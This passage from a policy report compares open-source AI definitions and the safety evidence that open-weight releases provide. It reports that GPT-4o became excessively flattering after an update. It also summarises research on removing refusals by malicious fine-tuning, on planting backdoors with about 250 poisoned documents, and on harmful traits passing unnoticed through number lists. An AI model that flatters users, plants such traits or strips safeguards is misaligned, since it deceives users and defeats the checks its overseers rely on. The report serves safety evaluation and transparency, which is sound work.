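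Even vetted researchers usually cannot inspect material that is illegal to hold, so the public has to rely on organisations with legal permission. For other hazardous material, a developer could ask an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, to inspect the filter and publish its findings. The developer would also publish a hash of the filter, so that it could not later substitute another unnoticed. The assessor might check a random sample of 3,000 documents that the filter had kept. If none were dangerous, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of all the kept documents were. In a collection of 400 million, nearly 400,000 could still be dangerous, so the assessor would also have to search for documents the filter was likely to have missed and test the finished model for hazardous knowledge.

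## What safety testing needs from an open release

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) does not mention safety or risk. In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) says the definition does not guide or enforce responsible development, and refers readers to the OECD's AI principles.

The omission follows from the definition's purpose. The preferred form for modification covers what people need to change a model, which can leave out what safety testers need to judge it. For example, the seed merchant could fine-tune the gardening society's model without knowing how often it gives dangerous advice. A school that wants to put the model on its pupils' tablets needs to know that, even if it never modifies the model.

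Safety testers and people who modify a model use many of the same files. Both need the weights, and both can use the training text. But testers also need things that hardly anyone would use to change a model, such as old checkpoints and the results of earlier tests.

### Six tasks and the files they need

| Task | What testers need most | What OSAID 1.0 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous abilities | Weights, preferably including the base model; the developer's test code and results | Final weights; no results |
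| Checking whether safeguards survive fine-tuning | Weights, and ideally a twin model without the safeguard | Final weights; no twin |
| Tracing an output to its source | All the training text, including post-training examples | A description and lists of sources |
| Detecting test questions in the training data | The training text and the test questions | A description and lists of sources |
| Finding deliberately planted behaviour | Weights, training text, and a record of who or what wrote the text | Weights, a description and lists of sources |
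| Studying how a trait arose | Checkpoints, and the order in which the model read the text | Training code, but no checkpoints |

The OSAID's code clause mentions programs for validation and testing, which usually means checks on how well a model is learning. It is unclear whether the clause also covers safety tests that a developer runs after training. The OSAID does not require developers to publish the results of either kind of test, whereas every class of the Model Openness Framework requires evaluation results.

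Suppose a tester asks the society's model 100 questions about making poisons and it refuses 95 of them. The result shows how often the model refuses but little about its knowledge of poisons. She could measure that knowledge more directly with the base model, which is the model before it was trained to refuse. If the society keeps the base model private, she can fine-tune the refusals away, though her training may also change the abilities she wants to measure. Under the OSAID, the base model is at most an intermediate checkpoint, so the society can withhold it.

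A safety tester can check a safeguard by training the model on harmful examples and measuring how quickly the dangerous answers return. This takes only the weights and some computing time. The result is easier to interpret if the developer also publishes an otherwise identical model without the safeguard, as EleutherAI did with its filtered models. None of the definitions requires this second model, and if the safeguard is part of pretraining, the second model costs about as much as the original.

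Outside tests of safeguards matter because designers tend to overrate their own work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that designers often claim their post-training safeguards resist thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The two figures are not directly comparable because one step can use many examples.

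Checkpoints help explain where a trait came from. If the society's finished model outputs that foxglove tea is safe, the tester can put the same question to earlier versions. With 100 checkpoints she needs only about seven tests, because each test halves the range left to search, provided the wrong answer persists once it appears. If it first appears between checkpoints 40 and 41, she still needs the training data to find out why. She can start with the text the model was trained on in that interval, about 100 megabytes out of ten gigabytes.

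### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, the company's researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing.

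The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and with some adjustment it kept its scores on general tests. They then trained one version on biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another on hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory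 procedures. The extra training in hacking made little difference. Every model, including o3, failed all the exercises on simulated computer networks unless it received hints.

*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field.

One of the biology tests shows why testing only the released version can mislead. It consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20 per cent. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it outscored the experts. A buyer who saw only the score of zero might conclude that the model knew nothing about the subject.

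Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models as they did gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. Their fairly small training data and simple tools could also have made gpt-oss itself look safer than it is. So could their decision not to put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining, which they acknowledge might have increased the model's abilities. Outsiders can't run that test because OpenAI has not published the documents. The case for keeping such documents secret is strong, so the developer or a trusted assessor would have to run it.

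METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI asked for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR made 17. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR counts eight. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR's main remaining concern was what OpenAI meant by "High". OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them even to METR. Readers of the study can therefore see the model's scores but cannot tell how close they came to OpenAI's thresholds for "High". Publishing the thresholds would have had little downside and would have made the results much more useful.

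### Searching the training data

AI2's tool OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) shows what testers can do with a model's full training text. It finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most distinctive, and shows the documents that contain them. For AI2's largest model at the time, it searched about 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training examples, in a few seconds.

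If the society's model recommended foxglove tea, such a tool might find the same sentence in a forum post. The society could then delete the post, look for others like it and warn users. But a match does not prove that the post caused the answer, since the model may have learned the claim from other pages that worded it differently. The tool would also miss paraphrases and translations. Still, it gives investigators a place to start, which a description of the data cannot do.

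The same text lets testers check whether a model was trained on their questions. Suppose a test contains 200 requests that a model should refuse, and the society used 50 of them in post-training. The model refuses all 50 and 90 of the other 150. Its score is 70 per cent, but its refusal rate on new requests is 60 per cent. With the society's 20,000 post-training examples, a tester could find the overlap in seconds and leave those requests out.

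Without the data, testers can write new questions that no model could have seen, but this is expensive. For one of the biology tests in the gpt-oss study, OpenAI had specialists write down laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online. It kept 52 of them, then had 12 experts with doctorates take the test as a human baseline. The questions also lose their value if someone publishes them and later models train on them.

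### Whether published data reveals tampering

In the Debian debate, Allbery argued that source code makes it possible, though never easy, to find a backdoor, and he expected the same of training data. People with the data could build tools, perhaps using other models, to look for the documents that caused the backdoor, and they could retrain smaller models without those documents. With only the weights, they would have to reverse engineer the model, which would be much harder.

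Research on poisoned training data makes his concern more pressing. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number hardly changed with size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and more complicated behaviour might need more documents. But anyone who can publish 250 web pages might be able to tamper with a model.

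Published data helps most when someone already suspects a problem. If the society's model keeps recommending one brand of fertiliser, a tester can search the text for the brand and might find 250 posts from a single website. Without a suspicion, the search is much harder. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a collection of 410 million documents, and 250 posts in a collection that size would be about one in 1.6 million. A program that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000 would produce 410,000 false alarms. At a minute each, checking them would take more than 6,800 hours.

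A dishonest developer could also leave the planted documents out of the published dataset. Auditors might detect the omission by retraining from one checkpoint to the next, but current methods can miss small amounts of undisclosed data. If someone else later plants a backdoor by fine-tuning the model and uploads the result, the original data won't reveal it. Anyone who distributes a modified model would have to publish the data they used as well.

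A trait can pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. In another experiment, a tendency to give harmful answers passed through numbers in the same way. A person reading the lists would have found nothing about owls or harm, and other models that checked the data also failed to detect the trait.

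Subliminal transfer largely disappeared when the two models did not start from the same base model, which limits the danger. A developer that trained on text from another model should disclose which model it was, so that testers can check whether the two share a base model and test for the other model's faults. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines used text from other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its open-weight model Inkling. Thinking Machines trained its own base model, so subliminal transfer is unlikely, but Inkling could still have learned habits that are visible in the text.

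Allbery's claim is right if it means that having the data makes it possible to find and remove some tampering. But tampering that no one suspects is not easy to find even with the data, and sometimes the text contains nothing a reader would notice. A developer that publishes all its data still needs to let people test the model itself.

### What developers report and what researchers want

Few developers report the kind of test that OpenAI ran. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025, one from each organisation. They looked for five kinds of safeguard that matter particularly for open weights:

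| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Marking the model so that people can trace copies | 0 |

In the same survey, developers reported any of these precautions for only two of the six image and video models, and for both they reported only data selection. Developers may have taken precautions without reporting them, and the survey did not assess quality.

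Practice has changed somewhat since then. The Chinese company Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 report mentioned none of the five safeguards, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and finally it released the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the source for this account. Z.AI wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so it is partly the company's description of itself.

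Thinking Machines also commits to safety testing and staged releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, and says that open models make training choices inspectable. However, people cannot inspect most training choices from the weights alone. In *Inkling*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the model card for the company's first release much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory, and the documentation of the training data almost empty.

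According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the ease of removing safeguards has raised the question of whether some open-weight models should meet special requirements. Tse and colleagues cite the report in support of giving auditors full access before release. Their own framework and the work of Casper and colleagues and METR suggest what a safety report should contain:

- **Dangerous abilities:** scores for the released model and for versions that the developer has deliberately tampered with, along with the attacker's assumed skill and budget.
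- **Comparison:** scores for models that people can already use, so that readers can judge what the release adds.
- **Thresholds:** the results that would have led the developer to withhold the weights, fixed before testing.
- **Filtering:** what the developer removed from the training data, how much, and how it checked.
- **Reasoning:** whether the model works through long chains of reasoning before it answers, and whether any safety monitor reads them or only the final answer.
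- **Recommended safeguards:** programs that screen requests and answers, with instructions for using them.
- **Changes:** which tests the developer repeated after altering the data, the training or the model's access to tools.

Anyone with the weights can switch off the recommended screening models, so these safeguards will not stop a determined poisoner. They would still help a school that wants to protect its pupils, since it has no reason to switch them off. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published screening models alongside their language models.

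Developers also need to provide a contact for reporting faults. When users found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company restored the previous version. It could not do that for users' copies of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. But a developer that learns of a fault can warn users, publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to replace the old one.

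Researchers may hesitate to report faults if they fear a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues write that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection for good-faith testing, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in its way. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets out how to report security faults and the conditions under which the company treats research as authorised. A developer of any size could publish a similar policy in an afternoon.

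Requiring these reports would not guarantee good tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, as needing research. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers might add superficial safeguards that do well only on the tests they choose. Publishing the method as well as the score would make this easier to spot. But a full method might help attackers, which is why OpenAI described its malicious fine-tuning only in general terms.

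### The burden on small developers

It would be absurd for the gardening society to spend a million dollars attacking its model to test the model's safety. If an open-source label required such a test, the society would have to give up the label, while OpenAI could easily afford to comply. The rule would favour the companies that open source is supposed to let people do without.

Duties can instead increase with a model's abilities. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive tests and outside audits for open releases that exceed the best closed models. Releases that match those models would undergo standard tests, and releases well below them would need only simplified tests and self-regulation by the community. Özcan and colleagues likewise expect open access to remain appropriate for most models. Tse and colleagues support their scale with research which found that larger models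 gain more dangerous ability when someone removes their safeguards. EU law already reserves its heaviest duties for models with systemic risk.

A proportionate report from the society might be two pages long. Volunteers could ask the model 200 questions about poisons, fine-tune it for an afternoon to remove its refusals, ask the same questions again and publish both scores. The report would also list what they had filtered out of the training data and give a contact email address.

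It is difficult to choose what to measure a model against. If the best closed models improve, a model "well below" them may still be more dangerous than any that existed two years earlier. Comparisons with other open models have a similar weakness. If each of ten releases scores only two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the total rise is 20 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend also assessing absolute risk, and they expect that even small open models may eventually reach "High". A small specialised model, such as one trained on virus genomes, could also be dangerous while scoring poorly on general tests. Fixed thresholds for particular dangers would deal with these cases better than comparisons with the frontier.

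### Documents and the freedom to use a model

Requiring developers to publish test results does not limit what people may do with a model. The duty falls on the developer who releases the weights, whereas a ban on using the model for surveillance restricts the person who downloads them. The source-code rule already specifies what a developer must hand over while leaving the recipient free to run the program for any purpose. If the society warned that its model gives unreliable advice about poisonous plants, the school would still be free to ignore the warning.

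Some other safety proposals do conflict with that freedom. The OSI requires the terms for a model's parameters to preserve the freedom to use it, so a developer could recommend a screening program but could not require people to keep it on. Tse and colleagues also refer to Chinese guidance that asks developers to specify prohibited uses. A developer could advise against these uses but could not prohibit them in an open-source licence. Tse and colleagues suggest giving the weights of intermediate-risk models only to approved researchers, but a release is not open source while access is restricted in this way.

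Reporting duties could still restrict people if they applied to everyone who shares a modified model. The seed merchant has the right to pass on his version, but he may not be able to afford to test it. A licence that required testing before sharing would take away much of that right in practice. If testing were required only for a label, he could still share the model without it.

The OSI describes its training data requirements as a baseline that others may add to, as the Digital Public Goods Standard does. A public body could therefore buy only open-source models that come with a safety report, without any change to the OSAID or the licences.

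## Five releases measured against the definitions

The definitions give the most divergent results for the releases that publish the most material. An Olmo model from AI2 probably qualifies as open source under the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) but not as free under the Free Software Foundation's criteria. OpenAI's gpt-oss meets neither standard.

The comparison covers five releases that differ in kind:

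- **Olmo 3.1**, AI2's update of Olmo 3 from December 2025, with 32 billion parameters
- **Apertus**, a 70-billion-parameter model from the Swiss AI Initiative
- **Nemotron Nano 9B v2**, from the chip maker Nvidia
- **gpt-oss**, OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025
- **DeepSeek V4 Flash**, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026 alongside the larger V4 Pro

Some of these developers have newer models. AI2 released Olmicro, a suite of five small models, on 30 November 2026, but all five are base models, so there is no post-training to assess. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) includes Nvidia's later Nemotron 3 Nano in its comparisons, but the main outside assessment of Nemotron's openness covers the older version. Among Chinese models, OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a challenger to the best frontier models, but DeepSeek V4 Flash is a better test case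 because there is a detailed audit of its disclosures.

### What each release contains

The Olmo column is based on AI2's own account, and the others mostly on outside assessments. A question mark means the point is not established, though the developer may well have published the item.

| | Olmo 3.1 | Apertus | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
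| Code to run the model | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Training code | Yes | Yes | Some tools | ? | No |
| Pretraining data or a description | The data | The data | Some datasets | Little or nothing | Too little to replicate the data |
| Post-training data | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Checkpoints | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Results on dangerous abilities | ? | ? | ? | Yes | ? |
| Tests after harmful fine-tuning | ? | ? | ? | Yes | ? |

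AI2 (2025) says in its announcement of Olmo 3 that it has released every component, including the data, code, weights and checkpoints. It also lists Apertus among other base models whose data, code and weights are all public. Apertus competes with Olmo, so AI2 has little reason to overstate how open it is.

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) independently audited what developers disclose about pretraining. They found that Olmo 3 and Apertus both come with training code and enough information for outsiders to replicate the data, while DeepSeek V4 Flash comes with neither.

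The evidence for the other two models comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A preliminary draft of its *Openness Index V1.0* puts gpt-oss in the lowest category for pretraining data, which covers developers that disclose nothing or refer to their data only in general terms. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave Nemotron Nano 9B v2 a score of 67 out of 100 for openness, against 89 for Olmo, and credited Nvidia with publishing reports, tools and datasets.

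### The verdicts

The verdicts below are interpretations of the definitions, not certifications. The failures are more certain than the passes because a release fails if it lacks any required part.

| Release | OSAID 1.0 | G7 label | Model Openness Framework | Free Software Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Probably passes | Open Source AI, possibly with Open Data | Probably Class I | Nonfree |
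| Apertus | Probably passes | Open Source AI, possibly with Open Data | Probably Class I or II | Probably nonfree |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Not established | Depends on the licence | Not established | Probably nonfree |
| gpt-oss | Fails | Open Weights AI | Probably no class | Nonfree |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Fails | Open Weights AI, or Weights Available AI if the licence restricts use | Probably no class | Nonfree |

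The G7's labels all require code for running the model. In the table, gpt-oss and DeepSeek V4 Flash are assumed to meet this requirement, since people already run both.

AI2 trained Olmo 3 partly on web pages that it cannot license for everyone to change and republish. The Foundation applies the four freedoms to training data, so Olmo 3 doesn't meet its definition. Apertus and Nemotron would probably fail for the same reason, because general-purpose models are normally trained on such pages. The Model Openness Framework accepts datasets under any licence, so these pages don't disqualify Olmo 3 from Class I.

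The G7's top label, Open Source AI with Open Data, is harder to apply. It requires all the training data to be available under an open-source licence, but it is unclear whether a licence for the collection is enough when the individual pages remain under copyright. Olmo qualifies if it is, but hardly any large language model could qualify if every page needs its own open licence.

Nathan Lambert of the Olmo team writes in *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* (2025), a post in the newsletter Interconnects, that AI2's post-training recipes use the output of other models, both open and closed. A company that sells access to a closed model may restrict what customers do with the model's output, so even text that AI2 commissioned may not carry all four freedoms.

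**A dataset without a full description.** Olmo could conceivably fail the OSAID, which requires a complete description of the data even when the data is published. None of the 14 most open releases in Islam and Zaman's audit, including Olmo 3 and Apertus, met the audit's test for stating how much of the pretraining text is in each language. A strict reader could call a description without those figures incomplete, but failing Olmo for this would be pedantic because anyone can calculate them from the published text. The G7 avoids the problem by asking for a description only of data missing from the release.

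Apertus's pass is less certain because the audit covered only pretraining. The OSAID also requires a description of the post-training data, and Class I of the framework requires intermediate checkpoints. If the Swiss AI Initiative withheld its checkpoints, Apertus would be in Class II at best.

Artificial Analysis' draft places Nemotron Nano 9B v2 among models whose licences allow commercial use without attribution but may contain other limitations. If those limitations restrict how people use the model, Nemotron fails the OSAID however much data Nvidia publishes, and it would also get the G7's lowest label, Weights Available AI. Nvidia could fix this by switching to OpenMDW, which it already uses for other models.

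**The missing data card for gpt-oss.** The same draft lists gpt-oss among models whose licences have no meaningful limitations, so it easily fits the G7's Open Weights label. It fails the OSAID, which requires a complete description of the training data, because OpenAI refers to that data only in general terms. Like the OSAID, Class III of the Model Openness Framework does not require the data itself, but it does require a data card. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI did not disclose enough to fill one in. Although gpt-oss is one of the best-tested open-weight models, it therefore probably misses Class III, the framework's lowest class.

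DeepSeek V4 Flash has the same problem with its data and also fails the OSAID's code clause, and a better licence would not fix either problem.

### Whether openness about data goes with openness about safety

OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the data behind gpt-oss. It was unusually open about safety, though, and published the results of its malicious fine-tuning tests, which few developers do.

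AI2 may have published tests of dangerous abilities that the table does not record, so the table does not establish that Olmo shows the reverse, with complete data but weak safety evidence.

Five releases could not show a general tendency even if the table were complete. A perfect match between two rankings of them would be suggestive, because unrelated rankings of five items match exactly only about once in 120 times. But these releases were chosen because they differ, and a different five might give another result. If neither Olmo nor Apertus has tests comparable to those of gpt-oss, then gpt-oss alone would disprove a rule that open data always accompanies the best safety evidence.

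There are practical reasons why a developer might attack its own model, as OpenAI did, without publishing its training data, or publish the data without running such attacks. The attacks take money and specialists, and a company has more reason to run them when its model is close to the frontier. Publishing data takes little extra work once a developer has decided to train only on text it is willing to share.

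Open data can also help outsiders produce safety evidence after a release. In *Ai2 releases new tools and models to help researchers study and build AI*, AI2 says that outside researchers have used its releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace where a model's reasoning came from. This is AI2's own account of its influence, but outsiders could hardly do such work with gpt-oss.

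Olmicro should make such work cheaper. AI2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints for the five models and says that pretraining the smallest takes about a day on eight chips. A university could use the checkpoints to find when an unwanted behavior appeared, then change the data and retrain the model. It would still need to test whether the finding applied to larger models.

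### Scores for 13 companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the company's main model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. Wan and colleagues collected the information for the other six, including DeepSeek, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked.

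The average score was 40.69. Companies usually disclosed some evaluation of their models' risks but were most secretive about training data, computing and how people use the models. The split in gpt-oss is therefore common among large developers. The risk evaluations were often hard to use because companies gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

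IBM shows that one company can be open about both training data and safety. It met 95 of the 100 indicators, of which 20 concern training data and ten concern risks and safeguards. Whichever five it missed, IBM met at least 15 of the data indicators and at least five of the safety ones.

A buyer can infer little about what else a company discloses from the fact that it releases weights. Publishing weights earns only one point directly. The five companies with open main models averaged about 50 points and the other eight about 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, less than the closed companies.

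The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but this exaggerates the change in behaviour because Wan and colleagues replaced many indicators and added companies. Some disclosures did disappear. For example, AI21 Labs reported the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index is not enough to judge the five releases. It did not score AI2, the Swiss AI Initiative, Nvidia or Moonshot, and it scored OpenAI for a closed model. OpenAI and DeepSeek were both in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36, although their open-weight releases differ greatly in the safety evidence they include.

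### Whether later releases keep disclosing

A developer that documents one model well may document the next one badly. Islam and Zaman tested this by applying 24 of the index's indicators, all concerning pretraining, to 41 releases from 17 families, all available by 29 August 2026. An OpenAI model extracted the evidence and proposed scores. One author then checked every score, and the other checked them again. The second author could see the earlier decisions, so the audit doesn't measure how often two people scoring independently would agree.

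Releases that Islam and Zaman classed as open source averaged 16.07 out of 24, and open-weight releases averaged 5.19. The lowest open-source score was 14, and the highest open-weight score was 10. The gap is partly a result of the method, because Islam and Zaman used access to training code and data both to sort the releases and to score them. Olmo 3 scored 17, Apertus 15 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 3.

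Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases within the same model family. The later release scored lower in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. DeepSeek's successive models scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3.

This is good evidence that disclosure does not reliably improve, but weaker evidence that it is getting worse overall. If each of the 17 changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would still be 11 or more falls about one time in six. A fall also does not prove that a developer became more secretive, because the audit credits an earlier description only if the developer states that it still applies. A company that changed nothing but did not say so would lose points.

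Islam and Zaman gave Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 the same total score, but the two releases disclosed different information. Olmo 3 gained three points for describing its web crawling, the mix of subjects in its data and the chips it used. It lost three on the amount of computation in the final training run, the provider of the computing and the models it was derived from. The missing computation figure would matter to someone estimating the cost of a rebuild, but someone investigating a biased answer would probably care more about the mix of subjects.

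An open-source label should therefore apply to a particular version. Olmo 2's documents, for example, do not show that Olmo 3 qualifies. A developer could use one page to follow Islam and Zaman's recommendation that each release state which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed.

### A ranking by openness

The European Open Source AI Index, based at Radboud University in the Netherlands, rates models on 14 criteria covering data, weights, code, documentation, access and licences. It rates data and weights twice, once for the base model and once for the version people use. The index grew out of a project that Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched in July 2023 to check companies' claims about openness.

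The European Open Source AI Index's list of 27 August 2026 has about 120 entries. Apertus is second and Olmo 3 is fourth. Llama Nemotron, an Nvidia model built on Meta's Llama 3.3, is about a third of the way down, and gpt-oss is halfway. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are lower still. The last entry is Lumo, an assistant that the Swiss company Proton calls open source. The index found nothing open about it in an earlier fact-check.

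This order broadly matches the verdicts on the five releases, though the list includes older or different models from Nvidia and DeepSeek. Small differences in rank matter little because many entries appear to be tied.

BLOOM ranks third in the index, just above Olmo 3, even though it fails the OSAID because its licence bans some uses. Licences are only one of the index's 14 criteria, so thorough documentation can make up for a restriction that would disqualify a model under the OSAID. A researcher who wants to study a model's data may prefer the index's approach, but BLOOM's high rank doesn't help a company whose intended use the licence bans.

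IBM's Granite is more than halfway down the European index, below gpt-oss, although IBM had the highest score in Wan and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company can score well on that index by describing its data and usage policies, while its score on the European index also depends on whether people can get the data.

None of the European index's 14 criteria covers testing for dangerous abilities. As a result, gpt-oss gets no separate credit for OpenAI's fine-tuning study, and a developer could reach the top of the list without running any such tests.
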